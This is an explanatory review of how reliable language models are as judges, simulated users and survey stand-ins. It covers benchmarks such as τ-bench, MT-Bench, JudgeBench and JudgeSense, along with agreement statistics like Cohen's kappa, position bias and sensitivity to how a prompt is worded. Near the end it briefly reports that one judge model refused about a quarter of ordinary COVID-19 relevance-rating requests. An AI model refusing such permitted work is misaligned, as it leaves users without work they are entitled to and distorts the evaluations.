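# How reliable are language models as judges and simulated participants?

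## What judges, simulated users and stand-in parties do

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written instruction, called a prompt. People first used these models to write, answer questions and code. Since about 2023, they have also used them for four jobs that used to need another person: marking work, acting as the customer in a test, filling in questionnaires and bargaining over prices. How far anyone can rely on the results depends on the job.

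A judge is a language model that scores, ranks or picks between pieces of work. Suppose a company has rewritten its chatbot and wants to know whether the new version is better. It puts 1,000 customer questions to both versions, shows a judge each question with the two replies, and counts how often the judge picks the new version's reply. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) points out that expert human ratings are costly and hard to scale. A model's ratings are quick and cheap. Older automatic measures are cheap too, but they mostly count the words a text shares with a reference text. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) reports that these counts often track human opinion poorly on complex or creative tasks.

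A simulated user is a language model that plays the user in a conversation with an AI agent under test. An agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions such as looking up an order or changing a booking. Without simulated users, an airline testing a booking agent would have to pay people to type the same requests repeatedly. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) used models on both sides in *τ²-Bench*, so they could run 279 customer-service tasks once each for about $40.

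A simulated respondent is a language model that answers a survey or takes part in an experiment in place of a person. The simplest way to make one, according to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), is to give a model traits such as an age, a gender and an education level, and ask how such a person would respond. Gallup, the polling organisation, is testing a method that uses in-depth interviews. About 1,000 members of its American panel have been interviewed since autumn 2025, and Marlar and Ritter's *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* describes how Gallup and the company Simile use the transcripts to predict answers to new questions. Gallup does not include the predictions in its published estimates. Simulated respondents are attractive mostly because they save money. One survey provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000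 people, according to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*.

A stand-in party is a language model that negotiates, trades or votes on behalf of a particular person or organisation. A small importer might give a model a ceiling price and a delivery date and have it haggle with forty suppliers overnight, which the owner has no time to do. A judge's bad verdict distorts a measurement and someone may still catch it, but a stand-in's bad offer may already bind the importer by the time anyone notices.

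*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) traces the use of judges to MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two ways of comparing chatbots that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023. In the same year, Argyle and colleagues gave the model GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in an American election survey and collected its answers, a method they named silicon sampling. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a customer-service test that many later ones copy, including *T1-Bench* (2026) and *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which expands the original two subject areas to ten. The use of judges has grown fastest. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,334 papers on computer-generated text and found that under 1% used judges before 2023. In 2025, 46% used judges and 43% used human evaluation, but only 16% checked the judge against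 people. The data on simulated respondents is less complete. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports that silicon sampling accounts for 34% of the papers on language models and surveys in one 2025 review. In a survey of 3,198 market researchers, 69% said they had used synthetic responses in the past year, according to Research Live's *Researchers predict synthetic responses will dominate in coming years*, though the survey came from Qualtrics, a vendor with an interest in the answer.

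### How a judge gives its verdict

In a pairwise choice, the judge sees two answers to the same question and names the better one or declares a tie. The tester adds up the wins. Nobody has to define a scale, but the result is only relative, so an answer can win even when both are bad.

In numerical scoring, the judge rates one answer at a time, say from 1 to 10, without comparing it with another answer, and the tester averages the ratings over many questions. Because the meaning of a 7 isn't fixed, a judge may rate every answer between 7 and 9, and two judges may use the same scale quite differently.

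With a rubric, the tester first writes a list of yes/no criteria. For a medical answer, these might include "gives the correct dose" and "tells the reader when to call a doctor". The judge answers each one, and the tester either counts the yeses or requires every answer to be yes. Silva and colleagues describe a strict version in which the judge returns a single true or false for the whole list. A human can check a rubric verdict line by line, which is harder with a single score such as 7. However, the judge doesn't assess anything the list leaves out.

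The judging format can decide which reply wins. Suppose one reply meets four of five criteria but gets the dose wrong, while another meets three and gets the dose right. The first wins on a simple count, but a sensible judge asked which reply a patient should follow would pick the second.

### One customer-service test, step by step

τ-bench tests agents that work for a shop or an airline. In one of the shop tasks the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and also to swap a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions available. If the shop will do only one of these, Davis prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to hear both amounts. Davis is also in debt, sad and brief. The shop's rules allow one return or one exchange per delivered order. So the agent should explain that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and then return the bottle.

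Before any conversation starts, people have to prepare a database (500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders for the shop), tools that read or change it, a policy document for the agent, and an instruction for the simulated user that the agent never sees. That instruction must leave exactly one acceptable outcome. If it named no payment method, the simulated user might choose a different one on each run, and even an agent that made no mistakes would fail some of them. To find such faults, Yao and colleagues ran every shop task at least 40 times with one agent and inspected the tasks it hardly ever passed, but some faults remained. They traced four of 40 failed runs by GPT-4o, the best agent they tested, to a typo or an ambiguity in the instruction.

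Next the simulated user opens the conversation. It sees the instruction and the messages so far, but not what the agent does with its tools. It may forget something the customer wants, or agree to something the customer would refuse. In one run, the agent recommended a lamp and the simulated user accepted it without checking that it had the right features. Yao and colleagues partly defend such lapses, arguing that real customers make them too and a good agent should cope. That is fair only if the lapses resemble those of real customers. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) points out that builders of such tests have widely adopted simulated users without checking this.

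The lapses are common enough to matter. Barres and colleagues had two people read each of a sample of conversations and mark every mistake by the simulated user, here GPT-4.1. They found mistakes in 47% of the airline conversations and 40% of the shop conversations. Most were harmless, but in 13% of the airline conversations and 12% of the shop ones they made the task impossible, so even a perfect airline agent would complete only about 87% of its tasks. In a new set of telephone-support tasks, the simulated user had a mock phone with a limited set of controls, such as a switch for airplane mode. There, mistakes occurred in 16% of conversations and made the task impossible in 6%. Barres and colleagues attribute the drop to the controls, which leave the simulated user less room to improvise.

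The agent reads each message and either replies or calls a tool, up to 30 actions in all. The test is meant to find the agent's errors. In just over half of the 36 GPT-4o failures that were the agent's fault, it gave a tool the wrong details or the customer the wrong information. In most of the rest, it misapplied the shop's rules or left part of the request undone. A bug in a tool's code can also cause an agent to fail the test even if it did everything right.

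When the simulated user ends the conversation, a fixed rule scores the run 1 or 0 by multiplying two checks. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the correct actions would have produced. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, here the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The rule is fast and consistent, but it can pass bad runs and fail good ones. It passes an agent that breaks the shop's policy by returning the bottle without asking Davis to confirm, and fails one that gives the saving as "about $54". *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds that the rule can reject a valid solution that the task's author did not foresee.

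A tester can instead have a judge score the transcript. The judge can check, for instance, whether the agent asked for confirmation first, which would catch the careless return. Judges also have weaknesses. Silva and colleagues list several, including a preference for longer answers and for the output of models similar to the judge.

A single run is weak evidence because the simulated user words its request differently each time. Yao and colleagues report pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate runs of a task. If it succeeded in c runs out of n, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(c, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs from c. Three successes in four runs give 3/4 for k = 1, 3/6 for k = 2, and zero for k = 4. GPT-4o passed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single run, but its pass^8 was under 25%.

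### Reliability and validity

A model is reliable if it gives the same answer when nothing relevant has changed, and valid if its answer measures what it is supposed to measure. A judge is usually supposed to measure the quality of the work as a competent reader would see it. A simulated user should show how the agent would fare with real customers, and a simulated respondent should answer as the people it simulates would have. A stand-in party is valid if it acts as the person it represents would have wanted.

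Reliability is much easier to check than validity, but it does not imply validity. If the first answer is better in five of ten pairs, a judge that always picks the first answer gets five right, as random guessing would on average. Yet it gives the same ten verdicts on every run, so its test-retest agreement, meaning how often a model repeats its verdict on an identical prompt, is 100%. Norman and colleagues use the same imaginary judge to make this point, and among 21 real judges they found two that repeated themselves almost perfectly while strongly favouring answers in one position. Unreliability does damage validity, since a judge that gives opposite verdicts on the same pair must be wrong at least once.

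Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an option because of where it appears in the prompt. Testers can detect it by showing the judge every pair of answers twice, once in each order. A judge that goes by content picks the same answer both times, so it picks the first-placed answer in half of the showings. Norman and colleagues measure the bias as the distance from that half, which gives this judge a score of 0 and a judge that always picks the first answer the maximum score of 0.5. A judge that always picked the longer answer would also score 0 and have perfect test-retest agreement, but its verdicts might be worthless.

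Test-retest agreement also depends on sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters a model's output. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. At temperature 1 the program draws a word according to those probabilities. Lower temperatures shift weight towards the most likely word, and at 0 the program always picks it. Suppose a judge gives "first" a probability of 70% and "second" 30%. At temperature 1, two runs agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). At temperature 0 they should always agree, even though the judge's probabilities are still 70% and 30%. In the earlier studies that Norman and colleagues cite, judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. An agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without its temperature. Yao and colleagues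 set the agent to 0 and the simulated user to 1, so that the user's behaviour varies and the agent's varies as little as possible.

People disagree too, so any comparison between a model and a person needs a human baseline, which is how closely people match each other, or themselves later, on the same task. Yang and colleagues had language models sort research papers and compared the results with human readers' answers on a sample of 110. On whether a paper concerned text generation at all, the models matched the human answer 77% of the time, while two human readers matched each other only 82% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because the models were scored against a settled answer, in which a third person had decided the cases where the first two differed. On a yes/no question the third person must side with one of the two, so each reader matched the settled answer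 about 91% of the time on average (82 plus half of the remaining 18), with the advantage of having helped to settle it. The models therefore fall 14 points short if the human baseline is 91%, and five points short if it is 82%.

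## Studies of agreement with human verdicts and known answers

Researchers usually check a judge by running it on items that already have a label, a verdict accepted as correct, and counting the matches. *PLawBench* (2026), which tests language models on legal work, is a typical example. Its developers sampled at least 10% of the questions from each area of law, had three legal experts grade every response, and gave the same responses to three candidate judges. They chose Gemini 3.0 Pro because its scores correlated best with the experts'. Correlation is a weaker requirement than agreement, since a judge that scored every answer two points higher than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them.

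Checks like this are easy to run and produce a single number. The meaning of that number depends on where the labels came from and how the tester counts matches.

### Where the labels come from

The labels in MT-Bench record which answers people preferred. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 two-part questions, collected answers from six chatbots, and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, which of two answers was better. One question, which has no answer key, asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the readers 85% of the time, while two readers agreed with each other 81% of the time. GPT-4's figure depends heavily on which chatbots are paired, because agreement was about 70% when they were close in quality and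 nearly 100% when one was far better.

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other because people make different mistakes. Suppose each reader picks the better answer 90% of the time, independently of the others. Two readers then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a judge that makes no mistakes agrees with each of them 90% of the time. On this simple model, if readers agree with each other 81% of the time, no judge could agree with them more than about 89% of the time. Some of the readers' choices were also fairly tentative. When Zheng and colleagues showed them a GPT-4 verdict that contradicted their own, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%.

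Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) labelled answers in *JudgeBench* by objective correctness because, they argue, people judging hard questions may favour answers that look plausible or are simply longer. They took exam questions, logic puzzles, competition maths and programming problems with known answers, had GPT-4o attempt each one several times, and kept only those it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Each of the resulting 350 pairs contains a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so a judge can't rely on differences in style between models.

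*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. Each item pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one, and people have verified which is which. The benchmark mixes several kinds of label. Its pairs include working code against code with a bug, a refusal against a harmful reply, and an MT-Bench answer rated 10 against one rated 1. Lambert and colleagues wanted pairs with a checkable reason for the choice, because the people who labelled older preference collections disagreed so often that no model can exceed 60% to 70% accuracy on them.

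### Cohen's kappa

Some matches are luck. Cohen's kappa measures the agreement between two raters after subtracting what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

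Suppose a person accepts 80 of 100 chatbot replies and a judge accepts 90. They both accept 75 and both reject 5, so they agree on 80 and p_o is 0.80. By chance, both would accept 72% (0.8 × 0.9) and both would reject 2% (0.2 × 0.1), so p_e is 0.74. Kappa is then 0.06 / 0.26, or about 0.23. If each had accepted half the replies, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60. A judge that accepted everything would also agree with the person on 80 replies, but its kappa would be zero.

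Kappa can also mislead when the preferred answer is always in the same position. One standard way of loading RewardBench puts it first in every pair, so a judge's raw agreement is how often it picks the first answer. The agreement expected by chance is the same number, so kappa is zero for every judge, even a perfect one. Norman and colleagues had predicted that RewardBench would be useless for this reason, but after they shuffled the order, every judge's kappa was above 0.6.

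### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind in March and April 2026. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models made by nine companies, all at temperature 0, using three procedures. The agreement test compared each judge's single verdict on each pair with the label. The consistency test gave 17 of the judges the MT-Bench and JudgeBench pairs three to five times in each order. The bias audit gave all 21 judges the MT-Bench pairs in both orders and also checked whether verdicts correlated with answer length.

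| Benchmark | Pairs | Raw agreement, lowest to highest judge | Kappa, lowest to highest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | 78.8% to 85.1% | 0.376 to 0.511 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 64.5% to 96.4% | 0.271 to 0.875 |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | 82.9% to 95.6% | 0.616 to 0.898 |

MT-Bench barely separates the judges. GPT-4 reached 85% agreement in 2023 and the best of the 2026 judges reached 85.1%, as one would expect if disagreement among the readers limits the score. Three generations of OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4) have kappas of 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench, but 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench.

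Judge rankings shift from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.3 70B comes 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places according to the full table, although the abstract gives the largest shift as 14. MiniMax M2.7 rises from 17th to 5th. Some of this movement occurs because the scores on MT-Bench are so close. The judges in 5th and 15th place differ by only 0.03 in kappa, and a rough calculation puts the standard error of each kappa at about 0.015. Llama's 5th place is therefore weak evidence that it judges better than those ranked just below it, but its poor result on JudgeBench is real, with a kappa of 0.283 against 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6. Norman and colleagues write that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the top three on all three benchmarks, but their table puts Opus fourth on RewardBench, by only 0.001.

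The judges were not fully repeatable even at temperature 0. Norman and colleagues measured test-retest agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two runs. Alpha averaged 0.944 on MT-Bench and 0.913 on JudgeBench. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, with an alpha of 0.992, but it also had the worst position bias. Its bias of 0.192 means it favoured one position in 69% of showings. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias (0.002).

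A judge with a low bias score can still be sensitive to the order of the answers. MiniMax M2.7 has a bias of only 0.020, yet swapping the answers changed its verdict on 18% of MT-Bench pairs, almost as often as for Qwen 3 8B. Its bias was low because the changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. For most judges, order mattered more on harder material. On average, swapping changed 10% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. The figure rose from 13% to 38% for GPT-4o-mini, but fell from about 4% to about 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

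Verdicts were almost uncorrelated with the difference in length between answers, with a correlation below 0.011 for every judge. This is encouraging, but the measure doesn't hold quality constant. Padding an answer without improving it would be a more direct test. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from their single set of instructions.

They propose five minimum checks before anyone relies on a judge:

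- Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure.
- Show every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
- Repeat the test at least three times at temperature 0, without reusing stored responses.
- Use at least two benchmarks, one with preference labels and one with correctness labels.
- If test-retest agreement is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10.

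These five checks are sensible, but MiniMax M2.7 would pass the position check, so testers should also report how often swapping the answers' positions changes the verdict. A larger gap is that none of the checks requires labels from the tester's own task. A judge meant to grade replies to insurance complaints could pass all five without anyone having compared its grades for such replies with a person's.

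The study is also limited to English text and one prompt template. Many of the newer models can write out their reasoning before answering, but Norman and colleagues switched this off or restricted it to make the judges comparable. The two Gemini Pro models were still allowed a small amount of reasoning. Tan and colleagues found that o3-mini's JudgeBench score rose from 71% at its lowest reasoning setting to 81% at its highest, so the 2026 figures may understate what some of these judges can do in normal use.

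### How much of the MT-Bench gap is due to chance

On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to kappa's correction for chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three possible verdicts (first, second or tie). They say that raw agreement of 80% to 85% then corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

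The arithmetic is wrong. With chance agreement of one third, 85% agreement gives (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. A result of 0.48 would require chance agreement of about 71%.

Ties explain most of the discrepancy. The raw figure excludes pairs that the human labelled a tie, while kappa evidently includes them. Norman and colleagues don't say so, but their appendix lists the MT-Bench verdicts as A, B or tie. Their JudgeBench results also suggest that ties are handled differently in the two figures. No JudgeBench label is a tie, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 96.4% should give a kappa of about 0.93. It is instead 0.84, which fits if the judge called a tie on about 5% of pairs and the raw figure excluded those pairs.

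Zheng and colleagues' 2023 results allow a cleaner test because they include GPT-4's agreement with people both with and without ties. Agreement is 85% without ties and 66% with them. If chance agreement is one third, the 66% corresponds to a kappa of 0.49, very close to the 2026 values. Of the 36-point gap between 85% and 0.49, 19 points come from including ties and 17 from correcting for chance. In the same calculation for the 21 newer judges, correcting for chance accounts for 16 to 21 points, or about half of each gap.

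The other half is mostly real disagreement about when two answers are equally good. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know which of two chatbots wins more often, but it matters a great deal to someone asking whether a new version differs from the old one. A judge that rarely calls a tie will usually pick a winner even when the answers are equally good.

The gap between raw agreement and kappa can depend on the judge, although Norman and colleagues say it depends only on the benchmark. With two equally common labels, kappa is 2p_o − 1, where p_o is raw agreement, so the gap equals the judge's error rate. Claude Sonnet 4 is wrong on 5.6% of RewardBench pairs, and its gap is 5.8 points. On JudgeBench, the gap runs from 8 points for the best judge to 38 for the worst. Norman and colleagues' advice to report kappa still holds, provided the raw agreement reported next to it covers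 the same items.

### JudgeBench scores since 2024

JudgeBench shows a judge each pair of answers in both orders and counts contradictory verdicts as wrong, so a judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%. When the benchmark came out, GPT-4o scored 51% with a plain prompt and 57% with one that told it to work out its own answer first. Tan and colleagues described this as little or no better than guessing. It was better than guessing under their scoring rule, but GPT-4o was still wrong or inconsistent on almost half of the pairs. PandaLM, a small model trained specifically for judging, scored 13%, which is possible only because contradictions count as errors.

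By spring 2026, Norman and colleagues had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 95.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 96.4%. They scored each judge on a single showing of the answers, which is more lenient, and GPT-4o got 67% in their test. The change in scoring and prompt therefore seems to add about ten points for a model like GPT-4o. It can't explain much of the rise in the top scores, because swapping the order of the answers changed only 2% of the two leading judges' verdicts.

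A newer model isn't always a better judge. Norman and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini, with its reasoning switched off, scored 69.6% on JudgeBench pairs, while the older GPT-4.1-mini scored 73.8% on the same pairs.

The wrong answers in JudgeBench are mistakes GPT-4o made in 2024, which also limits what a high score shows. Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, and that model scored 45% as a judge on this set, compared with 64% on GPT-4o's pairs. A 2026 judge that catches nearly all of GPT-4o's errors may do much worse on a current model's errors, which are usually what a tester needs it to catch.

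Tan and colleagues also compared a model's accuracy as a judge with its accuracy when it answered the questions itself. The two were close overall (57% and 55% for GPT-4o) but differed more in some subjects. GPT-4o judged maths answers better than it solved the problems (75% against 59%), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the coding problems but judged only 64% of the coding pairs correctly.

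### Labels that qualified people dispute

For many tasks there is no answer key, and competent people give different labels. A tester usually asks several people to pick one option each and takes the majority as the truth. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that this can favour the wrong judge. They point out that even a single person may think both "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable labels for a comment, because the instructions don't define toxicity or the comment lacks context.

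Forcing raters to choose one label loses information when they think more than one fits. Suppose 100 people label a comment and split evenly. Perhaps 50 are sure it is toxic and 50 are sure it isn't, or perhaps all 100 think either label is defensible and choose at random. The recorded labels are the same either way. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the underlying views from forced choices unless the instructions say what to do when more than one label fits, for example by adding a "maybe" option only for those cases.

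Forced labels can make a judge look worse than it is when people and the judge settle such cases differently. Suppose both would accept either label for some comments, but when they must choose one, people usually answer "not toxic" and the judge usually answers "toxic". The judge scores badly, although it and the people would accept the same labels for every comment. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking people and judges for every label they consider reasonable, and comparing those sets. Whoever uses the results can then decide how to treat the borderline cases. A moderator of a children's forum, for example, might remove anything that a substantial share of people could reasonably call toxic.

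They tried both methods on 11 rating tasks with eight commercial models. The judge chosen using forced labels sometimes performed up to 30% worse than the one chosen by their own method. In the toxicity task, ranking by forced labels put Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh of eight, but Mistral Small came first when they compared full sets of reasonable labels. These results depend on accepting that the sets are the better standard, which seems right for toxicity or helpfulness but much less relevant to a maths answer.

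Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, suggest another reason for disagreement: people and judges often agree on the qualities of two answers but weigh them differently. They had 21 judges compare pairs of answers overall and on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. After they dropped two judges for severe position bias, the remaining 19 agreed on 86% of attribute comparisons even when they picked different winners. In one case, the judges split 11 to 8 over two home-workout plans, yet all 19 rated the same plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer rated the other more insightful. Seven people also agreed more often on attributes (92% of comparisons) than on overall choices (62%). But that human study covered only 23 cases, and Cao and colleagues had picked nearly all of them because models disagreed.

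Agreement is weaker on some of the attributes that matter most. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So a good part of the disagreement is about facts rather than taste.

A benchmark's labels reflect a particular weighting of attributes such as length. Longer answers tend to win in one of the preference collections that Cao and colleagues used and lose in another, so a judge with a fixed preference about length can't suit both. When they fitted new weights to each collection's labels and left the judges' attribute comparisons unchanged, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. Some judges that score badly on a benchmark are therefore applying a different standard from the one behind its labels. Testers should decide which standard they want before treating the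 score as a measure of skill.

### Cultural errors

The benchmarks above use answers that most educated English speakers could assess, given enough time. *JuICE* (2026) tests judges on mistakes that are obvious mainly to locals. One story, set in Bangladesh, puts a character in a coffee shop, but a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. Another, set in Indonesia, uses jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesians associate it with funerals and ceremonies. Neither is a factual error that a search would turn up.

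The benchmark covers 1,050 responses to everyday requests, such as writing a story or giving advice, for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two native speakers from a pool of 44 and two language models independently marked the errors in each response. Native speakers then reviewed the marked passages, and only the errors that every reviewer accepted stayed in the benchmark. This left 7,470 errors, in English and the main language of each country.

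A judge has to find these passages in the full response. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of them, and 46% of the passages it flagged were on the list. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.51. Two models helped to compile the list, so it leans towards errors that models can find. No judge caught more than 48% of the errors that people had found.

The six best judges were worst at noticing when a response left out something important, catching only 19% to 31% of such errors. They caught 38% to 69% of plain factual mistakes about a culture. So a judge may catch a wrong date for a Korean holiday but still pass a description that omits an important part of the holiday.

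*JuICE* also shows that raw agreement can make a judge look more reliable than it is. In a second task, the judge sees one sentence at a time and says whether it contains an error. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 85% of sentences but found only 24% of the faulty ones. The model's published scores imply that about 18% of sentences were faulty, so a judge that marked every sentence error-free would be right about 82% of the time. They also imply a kappa of only about 0.3 for the model.

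These labels are incomplete, so some passages counted as false alarms may be real errors that the reviewers missed or couldn't agree on. Most of the native speakers came from university communities or an online recruitment site, and older or less educated people might notice different errors. The main results don't include a score for a native speaker working alone, so it is hard to say how far 0.51 falls below a human baseline. Giving the judge definitions and examples of each kind of error helped only a little. With them, Gemma 4 31B found 39% of the errors instead of 34%, but more of its flags were wrong, and its F1 score rose from 0.43 to 0.44.

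## Experiments that reword, reorder or repeat a judge's task

A tester can check a judge's consistency without any labels by giving it the same tasks twice and counting the verdicts that change. The second time, the tester might reword the instruction, reverse the order of two answers, or change nothing. If the judge prefers a different answer after the order is reversed, at least one of its two verdicts is wrong, but the test can't show which.

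### Repeating the same question

A judge may change its verdict even when the same task is repeated, so not every change seen after rewording or reordering a task is caused by the edit. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the trials on a question went against its most common verdict, which Yagubyan calls the flip rate. The flips were concentrated in certain questions. The median flip rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but 28% of questions had a rate above 20%. One reached 56%, which is possible because the judge could also declare a tie.

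The flip rate understates how often two runs disagree. If 20% of trials on a question go against the majority and there are no ties, two runs disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

On the other hand, the pairs were harder to judge than most. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, and when the judges scored them one at a time, the two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The order of the answers also varied at random between trials, so position accounts for some of the changes. At temperature 0, the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

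Changes in a judge's individual verdicts often cancel out when a tester only wants to know which of two models is better overall. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes ten re-runs of such a comparison at temperature 0. One judge changed about 2.9% of its verdicts, yet the same model won every time. But that model was clearly stronger, and the winner might have changed between runs if the two had been closer in quality.

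### Two wordings, each asked twice

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) studied the wording of the instruction in *JudgeSense*, which replaces a version they withdrew. They took 880 items from collections that people had already labelled and gave them to 25 judges. There are four tasks:

- Factuality (250 items): is this statement true?
- Coherence (250 items): how well does this summary hold together, from 1 to 5?
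- Relevance (250 items): which of two passages better answers a query?
- Preference (130 items): which of two chatbot replies is better?

Each item had two instructions meant to be equivalent. One factuality pair was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." Each judge answered each version twice, giving four verdicts per item. All but one ran at temperature 0.

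The Judge Sensitivity Score, or JSS, is the share of items on which two verdicts match. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculate it once across the two wordings (JSS_para) and once across identical repeats (JSS_rep), then subtract:

ΔJSS = JSS_para − JSS_rep

Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time when the task was repeated but only 79.2% of the time when the wording changed.

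Without the subtraction, a tester would blame the wording for changes that happen by chance. But the subtraction can also make a very noisy judge look stable. Suppose a judge leans 70–30 towards "yes" under one wording and 70–30 towards "no" under the other. At temperature 0 it always answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other, so ΔJSS for that item is −1. At temperature 1 the same judge matches itself 58% of the time on repeats and 42% of the time across wordings, so ΔJSS is only −0.16. In general, the expected value for an item is

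−½ Σ (p_k − q_k)²

where p_k and q_k are the probabilities of verdict k under the two wordings. Random variation brings the two sets of probabilities closer together, which shrinks the result even if the wording still reverses the judge's usual answer.

In an extreme case, one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence rating on only 63.0% of items when the identical prompt was repeated. It matched on 62.8% of reworded items, so rewording seems to lower its agreement very little, even though its ratings are inconsistent to begin with. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore exclude a judge from a task's results if it matched itself on fewer than 90% of repeats, which removes 11 of 98 results. Without this rule, the average drop in agreement from rewording on coherence would be 15.8 points instead of 18.1.

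The software around a judge can have the same effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program that sent items in batches of 50. In that setup, the model matched its own coherence ratings on only 68% of repeats, and the apparent drop from rewording shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4. Testers should measure a judge in the software they will use.

### Which effects survived grouping by vendor

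| Task | Judges included | Average agreement lost to rewording | Clearly above 2 points after grouping by vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | 18.1 points | Yes |
| Factuality | 24 | 5.7 points | Yes |
| Preference | 20 | 4.5 points | No |
| Relevance | 24 | 3.4 points | No |

Seven of the 25 judges come from Alibaba. Models from the same company share training data and methods, so seven similar results from them are weaker evidence than seven from unrelated models. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore grouped the judges by vendor when they calculated the uncertainty, which made the standard errors about 1.4 to 1.6 times as large. They then asked whether each effect exceeded two points, the smallest effect they considered meaningful.

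Coherence and factuality passed their tests. Preference narrowly failed, because its p-value of 0.042 rose to about 0.08 after correcting for running four tests. Relevance failed more clearly. All four would have passed if the analysis had treated the judges as independent.

The average drop in JSS is reliably above zero on all four tasks, but this is a weak finding. By the formula above, the expected ΔJSS is negative whenever the wording shifts the judge's probabilities at all, so a large enough study would nearly always detect a drop. The size of the drop matters more, but Bellibatlu and colleagues set the two-point threshold only after seeing the first judge's results.

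### Why ratings from 1 to 5 were least stable

Agreement fell about three times as much for coherence as for factuality, mostly because coherence has five possible answers. A very small shift may change the rating of a judge that is close to the line between 3 and 4, and most of the changes were by one point on the scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the drop in agreement shrank from 18.1 points to 7.4. That is still the largest drop of the four, but only about 1.3 times the one for factuality.

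A judge may go from a confident yes to a hesitant one without changing its recorded answer, so steadier answers to a yes/no question don't mean that the judge's opinion is steadier. This may partly explain the small effects on the tasks with two options.

The choice of judge matters about as much as the choice of task. The loss on coherence ranged from 6 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 33 for Llama 3.1 8B. Among three sizes of Qwen 3, the bigger models weren't reliably steadier. Some judges also refused to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about a quarter of the relevance requests, which concerned COVID-19 research, while Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. Software that drops refusals without reporting them would score the two judges on different items.

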